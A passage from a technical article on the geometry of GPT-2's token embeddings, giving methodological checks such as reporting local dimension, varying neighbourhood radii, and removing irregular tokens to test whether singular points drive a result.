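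Working in the full space also has a drawback. Most of the 768 directions around a GPT-2 token lead to no other token, so a large derivative in one of them may describe behaviour that ordinary text never produces. The derivative is mathematically sound, but researchers need to test it on real prompts before using it as an explanation.

### Practical checks

Researchers can protect an analysis against most of these problems without settling whether the token subspace is singular.

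Studies that report a global dimension should also report local dimension. The median and quartiles of the local estimates across tokens show whether the global figure is typical. For GPT-2, studies should give these statistics with and without the shortest vectors, which inflate many of the estimates. Separate figures for number tokens, whole words and word fragments would show whether one group accounts for the result.

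Local analyses need to be repeated at several neighbourhood radii, because a conclusion that holds at only one may come from a junction, curvature or uneven density. For principal components, the variance threshold also needs to vary, and a random point cloud of the same size shows what score to expect without any structure.

One way to check whether singular points affect a result is to repeat the analysis without the irregular tokens. The manifold test gave 68 rejections in GPT-2, about 0.14% of the vocabulary. Removing these tokens can't change an average of one cosine similarity per token by more than about 0.003, so the check is of little use for vocabulary-wide averages. It is much more useful for distances along a surface, where one token can create a short cut. Because the singular point may lie near an irregular token and not at it, the check should also remove the token's closest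 neighbours. Removing the same number of ordinary tokens, with similar frequencies and vector lengths, then shows whether any change is larger than a random deletion would cause.
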